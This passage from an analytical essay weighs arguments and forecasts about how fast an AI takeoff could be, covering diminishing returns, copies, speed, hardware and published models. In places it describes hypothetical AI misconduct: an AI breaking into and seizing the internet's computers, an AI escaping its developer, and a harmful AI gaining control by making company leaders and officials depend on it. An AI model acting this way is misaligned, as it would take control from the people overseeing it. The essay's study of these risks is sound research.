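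The same commenter, Phil Goetz, thought Yudkowsky's intuition was convincing only if nothing in the process counteracted growth. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns. He suggested that bureaucracy holds back human economies, but thought an AI would have no such problem, and asked why it wouldn't "just stomp on the mechanism". This is a fair answer for bureaucracy, but a weaker one for long training runs and scarce chips, which an AI can't remove by deciding to.

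### The case for diminishing returns

The most serious objection is that improvements get harder to find. *Why AI may not foom* explains how this affects growth. Suppose an AI makes the improvements with the best return on effort first, and we group them into tiers that each double the quality of its software. If every tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling time stays constant. Growth slows if the work more than doubles and speeds up if it less than doubles.

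Chess is a common example of steeply diminishing returns. In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote for CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton, that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the algorithms' performance had both grown exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, an AI's rate of improvement might be proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. An AI at level 1,000 would then improve only three times as fast as one at level 10, and its growth would be barely faster than a straight line. Felten couldn't prove that machine design works like this, but he found it very plausible.

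The straight line depends partly on the scale used to rate chess players. A 100-point advantage means an expected score of 64%, and every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows whether the ability to design AI is more like the rating or the odds.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a longer case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, based partly on evidence from computer chips. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. But the number of transistors doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about 4.2 times. If chips had done the research themselves, and the amount of research had grown in proportion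 to their power, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty.

### Yudkowsky's answer in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky himself set out the case for diminishing returns, which he called an "intelligence fizzle". In this scenario, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the AI gains about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). When it adds this to its work, the gain rises only to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing to it. A million copies of a genius would then achieve little more than one copy, and life would go on much as before.

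Felten's version also uses a logarithm, but the AI in it keeps improving because it keeps working and its gains add up. So even very steep diminishing returns don't necessarily stop improvement.

Yudkowsky also described a middle case, "intelligence combustion," which he attributed roughly to Hanson. In this case, AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and the economy's doubling time falls to between a month and a year. This left more room for a gradual outcome than his 2008 slogan had, and he now called the size of the returns an open problem.

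His main argument against a fizzle came from the history of human evolution. If improving brains had become exponentially harder, each major advance should have taken evolution much longer than the last. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. By current estimates, each step took very roughly two million years.

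Yudkowsky called this version "incredibly oversimplified" and analyzed it further later in the paper. *New report*, a post announcing the paper, notes that selection pressure on intelligence probably increased over that period, which could have kept progress steady even as improvements became harder to find. The post also says the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers are almost certainly different. *Why AI may not foom* points out that evolution could change the number, density and connections of neurons, while an AI confined to its own machines can change only its software.

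The fossil record is reasonable evidence against the steepest kind of diminishing returns, at least up to human level, but it doesn't give a growth rate for machine intelligence.

### Measuring the returns

Since 2024, researchers have tried to measure returns to AI software research directly. They usually estimate how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, and call this number *r*. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before. This is equivalent to *a* being above 1 in the growth equation.

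The usual method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated how quickly the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling, mainly from the price of running open models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing the logarithmic rates gives 1.07.

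Tadepalli compared this result with earlier ones, including those from Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| What the researchers measured | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
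| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the computing needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Yudkowsky thought the returns would fall near the border between slowing down and speeding up only by an unlikely coincidence. The central estimates so far lie on both sides of that border, which is at 1, and most of the ranges include it. The ranges are too wide to show that the true value is close to 1, but the estimates don't support the idea that it must be far from 1.

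The data are also weak. Ho and Whitfill argue that work on this question has relied on flawed data and models, and they call for experiments. Chan and colleagues explain that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains credited to research may have come from more chips, which would make *r* too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make it too low. Researchers are also hard to count, and Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field.

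A single number may also leave out part of the problem. Standard models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher, which implies that some number of first-year students could replace a leading AI scientist. Tadepalli found this implausible and built a model with two requirements. AI must become cheaper to run, which provides more AI researchers, and it must learn to do a growing share of research tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only learns more tasks, a fixed supply of AI labor has to cover more and more of them.

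Both requirements were met in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each uncertain quantity from a range of published values. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The largest uncertainty was how quickly efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

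The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that an explosion requires AI researchers to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and to be able to substitute extra thinking for extra computing fairly easily.

Expert opinion is similarly divided. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill gave about even odds that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress. Davidson and Houlden later estimated the chance at about 60%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI.

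### How long an explosion would take

Chan and colleagues modeled a case in which the returns are above 1. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields of AI, which gives an *a* of about 1.39. They started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assumed that AI does all the research with no shortage of computing power or data. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

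On the same assumptions, the first ten doublings take about 17.5 months, and the tenth alone takes 12 days. Ten doublings would fit into three days only after about 19 earlier doublings had made the software half a million times as efficient. Software might have that much room to improve, since Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it could multiply the effect of existing computing power by about 10^13 before reaching its limits. But by then, a takeoff measured from human level would already have lasted about a year and a half.

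Research could also become much faster as soon as AI takes it over, before any further acceleration. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Simply dividing the 17.5 months by 8 gives about two months for the ten doublings. Dividing by 32 gives 17 days, which is close to a hard takeoff.

This calculation assumes an optimistic starting speed, strong returns, and no waiting for experiments or training. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that training a leading new model takes about three months, though improving a finished model takes much less time. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore makes an explosion a serious possibility, but suggests it would take months or years unless these delays nearly disappear.

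### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's other argument, which didn't depend on self-improvement, was that general intelligence might have a critical threshold, so that a mind becomes far more powerful once the last part is in place. He noted that people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but only people build nuclear reactors. Developers might cross such a threshold by making a few final changes to a program that had seemed unimpressive.

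He called this "only a light suggestion", because the two lineages have been separate long enough for many complex changes to evolve, and the human leap could be their sum. He also pointed out that evolution can't add one missing gear to a machine that was useless without it, since every stage had to work well enough to survive. He wondered whether the final changes had involved the brain's ability to model or control itself, or perhaps greater curiosity, and one reader suggested language.

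In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky also argued that steady progress in AI could look like a sudden jump because people misjudge the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the village idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, though we tend to put them at opposite ends. An AI might improve slowly for years while still seeming stupid, then pass from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky did not find this exact scenario plausible, because he expected self-improvement to make the rise uneven.

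*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, researchers publish a minor paper. When it goes from 66 to 200, also over a year, society changes completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

The essay also converts evolutionary time into AI time. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the roughly seven million years between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans correspond to about one year. Even this comparison, which the essay calls "very very unlikely and forced", gives a period much longer than days.

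Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes could produce large gains in those abilities. The essay compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales soar once it does. AI companies are already looking for any change that makes their products more useful, so they are less likely to overlook an easy one for long.

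Yudkowsky answered that early humans were not selected for building nuclear plants either. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for physics. He accepted that the path to general ability should look somewhat different when developers aim for it, but did not think this made a gradual path clearly more likely. This is a fair argument that a surprise is possible, but Christiano's reply still greatly weakens the comparison with apes, because AI developers test for many of the abilities that evolution ignored.

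### What people owe to culture

Much of the human advantage also comes from what people learn from one another. People with bodies like ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. *Why AI may not foom* points out that hunter-gatherers could not build machines a thousand times as impressive as a chimpanzee's tools, because they lacked the education modern engineers receive.

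In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that an important human advantage is the ability to learn what other people know, which lets knowledge accumulate over generations.

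Culture does not fully explain the leap from chimpanzee to human abilities, since chimpanzees raised by people do not become engineers. A small change in the brain may have made cumulative culture possible, which would be a threshold. But most of humanity's power came later, as people built up knowledge over tens of thousands of years. Language models learn much of this knowledge before they reach human level.

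### How long AI has taken to pass people

If the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale of intelligence, AI should cross the range of human ability quickly. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that the crossing took about 49 years in chess. The research group also studied draughts, Go, the video game StarCraft and the ImageNet test of image recognition.

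| Skill | Starting level | End level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Beginner | Superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Human beginner | Superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

Even the shortest of these times is 365 times as long as three days. For the games, the gap between beginner and champion was clearly large for the methods of the time. However, people did the research behind all of these programs, and each program had one narrow skill, so the figures are poor evidence about a general AI that improves itself.

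Language models are a closer comparison, and they have improved faster. Tadepalli cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and at that rate it grows a thousandfold in about 3.6 years. In mathematics, leading models got many school word problems wrong in 2022, and four years later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Yudkowsky was right that AI could go from unimpressive to extraordinary much faster than the history of chess suggested.

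The models have not passed people at everything at once, though. In October 2026, a month after OpenAI announced that proof, its agents were still completing, without help, fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. An AI can be better than any mathematician at one kind of work and worse than an ordinary researcher at another, so there may be no single day on which it moves from below the human range to above it.

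## How the reasons depend on one another

Reasons too weak on their own to support a takeoff lasting days might be strong enough together. Yudkowsky saw his own case this way. In December 2008 he called self-improvement the biggest factor behind a hard takeoff but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He also listed sudden gains in hardware, unused processor speed, poorly used data and a possible threshold in general intelligence.

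The strength of a list of reasons for a fast takeoff depends on how the reasons are related. Two accounts of an accident are better evidence than one if each person saw it separately, but not if both heard about it from the same neighbor. Mechanisms can also depend on one another. A thousand copies of an AI are useless without machines to run them, so copying and spare hardware are two parts of one reason.

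### What each reason needs

| Reason | What has to be in place first | What it provides | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic speed | Software that turns fast chips into fast thinking | More thinking per day | Multiplies it |
| Spare hardware | A working AI that can use more computing power | Room for faster AIs or more of them | Multiplies it once |
| Copying | Hardware for the copies, and work that thousands can share | More researchers | Multiplies it, usually by less than the number of copies |
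| Seizing the internet's computers | Skill at breaking in, and software that runs on scattered machines | More hardware | Multiplies it once |
| Reading the internet's text | An AI that reads well but has not yet read much | Knowledge | A single jump in ability |
| Rewriting its own code | Skill at AI research, and short rounds of testing | Better designs | Can raise it again and again |

The reasons in the first four rows all depend on computing power. Spare hardware supplies it, seizing other people's computers adds to it, and faster thinking and extra copies are two ways to use it. Yudkowsky presented unused processor speed as a kind of hardware overhang. Someone who lists all four as separate reasons may be counting the same computing power several times.

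The cluster described earlier produces ten million tokens a second, enough to run 200,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens a second each. At the 132 tokens a second of Claude Opus 5's fast mode, it can run at most about 76,000 copies. Multiplying the overhang argument's 200,000 copies by the fast mode's extra speed would therefore overstate the cluster's output.

Gains from better software are just as easy to count twice. In the usual models of a software intelligence explosion, each gain in efficiency already means more AI researchers, so adding a separate speedup for copying would count the same gain again. Similarly, an AI that learns more from text it has already read has improved its training method, so that gain should be counted under self-improvement.

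Some of the routes also conflict. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that an AI that escaped from its developer would probably lose a race to superintelligence against the AIs still inside the leading companies, because those companies control most of the chips it would need. It could not take over many other chips unnoticed, and the more it spread, the more likely people would be to unite against it. A scenario in which the AI uses both its developer's clusters and a network of stolen machines therefore needs a reason why the AI would not lose the clusters by stealing the machines.

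Finally, the factors in all the other rows help an AI rewrite itself only if it can use them in its research. Copies of the AI can suggest thousands of changes to a training method in an afternoon, but if each serious test takes a week on the whole cluster, most of those changes will have to wait.

### Multiplying a rate and making a jump

Speed and copying are the reasons most likely to strengthen each other, because their effects multiply. If faster thinking makes research 50 times as fast and extra copies make it 20 times as fast, the two together make it 1,000 times as fast, provided that they do not use the same chips and that the research can benefit from both.

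By contrast, an AI that masters a library in a week gains a fixed amount of knowledge, because it can't master the same library again the next week. Capturing ten million computers is also a one-time gain. The AI does more research every day afterward, but the pace doesn't keep rising unless it captures more computers or finds better software.

A single jump can still matter a great deal if the AI is close to criticality. Suppose that each improvement leads on average to 0.95 further ones. One improvement then leads to a total of 20, counting itself, before progress stops. If extra hardware makes each improvement lead to 10% more, the average rises to 1.045 and the process keeps growing. For an AI that started at 0.8, the same hardware would raise the average only to 0.88, and the total from five to about eight.

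This is the most convincing part of Yudkowsky's story about "eating the Internet", since a modest gain at the right moment can determine whether a takeoff happens, though not how long it lasts. At an average growth factor of 1.045 per round, ten doublings take about 157 rounds. That is six and a half days if a round takes an hour and 13 years if it takes a month, even though the jump itself might take only minutes in both cases.

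### Ten years of research in three days

Human researchers might take ten years to get from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. In that case, AI would have to make the research about 1,200 times as fast to finish it in three days.

Claude Opus 5's fast mode, which has a 50-fold advantage over a fast typist, provides an example for speed. An example for copies comes from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5 work together as "a near-perfect hive mind". If they replace 1,000 human researchers, the workforce becomes 400 times as large. At the square-root returns Hanson has suggested, it produces 20 times as much.

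| Assumption | Total speedup | Time for ten years of research |
|---|---|---|
| Copies alone | 20 | 6 months |
| Speed alone | 50 | 73 days |
| Speed and copies | 1,000 | 3.7 days |
| Speed and copies, but 1% of the work cannot go faster | 91 | 40 days |
| Unlimited speed and copies, but 1% of the work cannot go faster | 100 | 36.5 days |

Neither advantage alone would cut the time to anywhere near three days, but together they almost would. If returns to extra workers follow the more generous exponent of 0.8, the ten years of work would take less than 15 hours. This supports considering the reasons together, since a skeptic who dismisses them one at a time would miss their combined effect.

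But if 1% of a ten-year project has to proceed at its old pace, the project will take at least 36.5 days, no matter how fast the AI runs or how many copies of it work on the rest. For a takeoff to last three days, unavoidable waiting must make up less than about 0.08% of the ten years.

Defenders of a hard takeoff would dispute the 1%, arguing that a capable AI would choose research that involves little waiting and would learn far more from each experiment than people do. The scenario's Agent-5 might well need few experiments, since its lead over the greatest human researcher is double that researcher's lead over an ordinary scientist at a top lab. But Agent-5 is already superhuman, so its skill can't explain how an AI of ordinary human ability could reach that level within days.

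Skeptics would dispute the other inputs. The 50-fold figure measures how fast a model writes, which may be much faster than it does research. Running 400,000 copies at that speed would require generating about 53 million tokens a second, more than five times the output of the example cluster. And 1% is a very low estimate of the time spent waiting in a field that depends on training runs. If the ten years included ten successive 100-day runs that nobody could shorten, waiting would make up 27% of the work and the project would take at least 1,000 days.

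There is now a rough measurement of the combined effect in practice. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast.

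At that pace, ten years of progress takes almost six. Anthropic's models already write much faster than people, and the company can run many copies of them on some of the biggest clusters in the world. But speed and copies multiply only the part of the research that AI can do, and AI cannot yet do all of it. This is the main reason the total speedup is still about 700 times too small for a three-day takeoff. The speedup could rise quickly if AI becomes able to do the rest.

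### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book, Bostrom proposed a simple way to put all the factors into one expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so a system with low recalcitrance improves a lot with little effort. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one as lasting months or years. He thought a takeoff, if it happened, would probably be explosive.

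His main reason was that optimization power should rise sharply once the AI makes most of its own improvements. Speed and copying both increase that power. An overhang of hardware or unread text lowers recalcitrance, because people or the AI can improve the system just by giving it more machines or more to read. The two effects multiply, so a hundredfold rise in power and a twelvefold fall in recalcitrance would together produce the 1,200-fold speedup.

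The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is useful for checking that an argument has considered both. For example, a million AI researchers will not produce rapid progress if each new idea is a million times as hard to find. The ratio also helps catch double counting. Idle chips can lower recalcitrance by making one AI bigger or raise optimization power by running more copies, but the same chips can't do both at once.

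Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance is consistent with a takeoff lasting a day or a century. Recalcitrance is defined as the inverse of how much a system improves for a given effort, so the equation is true by definition. If recalcitrance stays constant and optimization power grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially, but the doubling time could be anything. Bostrom gave reasons to expect both quantities to change in ways that would speed up a takeoff, but he did not measure either of them. Later models are attempts to measure them.

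### What the combined models predict

Forethought's work in 2025 divided AI progress into three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% with chip production as well. These figures leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

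Adding the hardware loops makes an explosion more likely and can only speed up AI progress. But an explosion that depends on them would probably be less sudden than one driven by software alone. If the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, an explosion requires new chip designs, which take many months to reach the market in quantity, or new factories, which take years to build. Davidson and colleagues concluded that progress was unlikely to be extremely sudden because every loop has a built-in delay. They thought the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades.

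Davidson and Houlden's model of the software loop included the initial speedup from automation, the returns to further research and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated a chance of about 60% that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. The second outcome requires a speedup of only slightly more than tenfold, while fitting ten years of progress into three days requires a speedup of about 1,200-fold.

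The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) combines the automation of coding, growth in computing power and improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It runs from an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence, whose lead over the best people at virtually every mental task is twice their lead over the median professional. In the simulations, the time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence ranged from months to much longer, and in some cases the intelligence explosion died down until more computing power was available.

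The model's results depend heavily on whether research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With the median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if nothing else improved. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Start of a software intelligence explosion | More than ten years of further AI progress | About a 20% chance of less than a year |
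| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% chance of less than a year, 60% of less than three years |
| Lifland, interview published in August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Median of two years, with a 20% chance of more than about ten |
| Davidson's simple model, applied in November 2026 | AI of November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year, if software alone can sustain an explosion |

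Lifland's two years start from an automated coder, which may still be worse than people at deciding what to research, so they include some progress below human level. In the interview, Lifland also gave a median of 1.25 years from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. That suggests about nine months for the remaining stage, although medians of such lopsided distributions can't simply be subtracted.

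In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training needed to put software improvements into a new model, which lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also worried that an idealized model might miss some delays, and so gave a 25% chance that getting from an automated coder to an AI at the level of top experts would take at least six months, whatever the model predicted.

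Three months later, the group's forecast dates moved much closer, largely because of METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues now all expected AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development substantially. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, similarly suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the shift was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

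Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano, who once argued against Yudkowsky for a more gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. But these forecasts are about timing, and an event can be months away even if the process leading to it takes more than a few days. Mowshowitz makes the related point that recursive self-improvement does not begin at one fixed moment.

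Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that keeping this rule throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Those delays are small in a takeoff lasting a year or two, but a single two-week wait would make a three-day takeoff more than five times as long.

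Even forecasters who think superintelligence could be very close usually describe a takeoff of months or years. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, for example, describes vast improvement "on the scale of months-years". These forecasts don't rule out a takeoff of days, because the models behind them are speculative and rest partly on guesses. But their central estimates are much longer than those from the 2000s, even though the models combine most of the same mechanisms.

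### The argument from many routes

The best reply is that a hard takeoff needs only one route. The AI might find a much better algorithm, acquire a lot of hardware, cross a threshold in general intelligence or do something nobody has imagined. A skeptic has to believe that none of these routes would work. If there were five independent routes and each had a 20% chance of working, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one worked.

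This reply deserves weight, particularly against someone who rejects a hard takeoff because one proposed mechanism looks weak, and it is a fair reason not to treat the current models as complete. However, the 67% depends on the routes being independent, and most of those in the table are not. Copying, seized computers and spare hardware all require an AI that can already do research and make good use of more machines. They also require short rounds to produce repeated gains within days.

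Suppose there is only a 10% chance that an AI could make, test and install major improvements within hours. If all five routes depend on that, their combined chance can't exceed 10%, and adding more routes that depend on it doesn't raise the limit. If each route independently has a 20% chance when the condition holds, the combined chance is 6.7%, compared with 67% if the condition were certain to hold. These percentages are invented to show the effect of the shared condition.

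Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes an attempt to add up many small advantages. Skeptics had objected that a fixed supply of computing power would hold research back no matter how many AIs worked on it. The AI 2027 team looked for ways that intelligence could still help, such as AIs thinking faster even if adding more of them was useless. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most expected it to go somewhat faster. When the team let these small gains compound, the takeoff took about a year.

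A fast takeoff would not need short rounds if a single discovery let the next training run produce a vastly superhuman AI from methods that had previously produced an unimpressive one. The run could last 100 days, but the model might pass from human to superhuman ability during only a few of them, and outsiders might first see the finished result. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that a mind could become far more powerful after a few final changes. This route needs no stolen computers or large number of copies, but it does need an extraordinarily large gain from one discovery, and the gradual improvement of language models gives little reason to expect one.

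Skeptics can also double-count their objections. Scarce chips, slow experiments and long training runs are not three independent obstacles, because more computing power would ease all of them. An AI that found a way to learn from much smaller experiments could also weaken several objections at once. The many-routes argument is strongest when obstacles overlap like this, because a route nobody has thought of might remove the condition that blocks the other routes.

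### How much depends on a takeoff lasting days

Many current conclusions about dangerous AI do not require a takeoff lasting days or hours. The main thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with methods anything like the current ones, however long the rise to superhuman ability takes. In the scenario that Aaronson describes from the book, the AI builds robot factories before it releases the machines that finish wiping out humanity, so the danger does not arrive all at once.

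The AI Futures Project expects a slower takeoff but still wants companies to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, because it does not think they are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe by 2027. In the AXRP interview, Lifland described an AI with harmful goals that stays inside its company and keeps being useful. The company's leaders rely on it more and more, and within months it makes nearly all of their strategic decisions. Government officials then come to depend on it too. In this scenario, the AI gains control as fast as people choose to hand it over.
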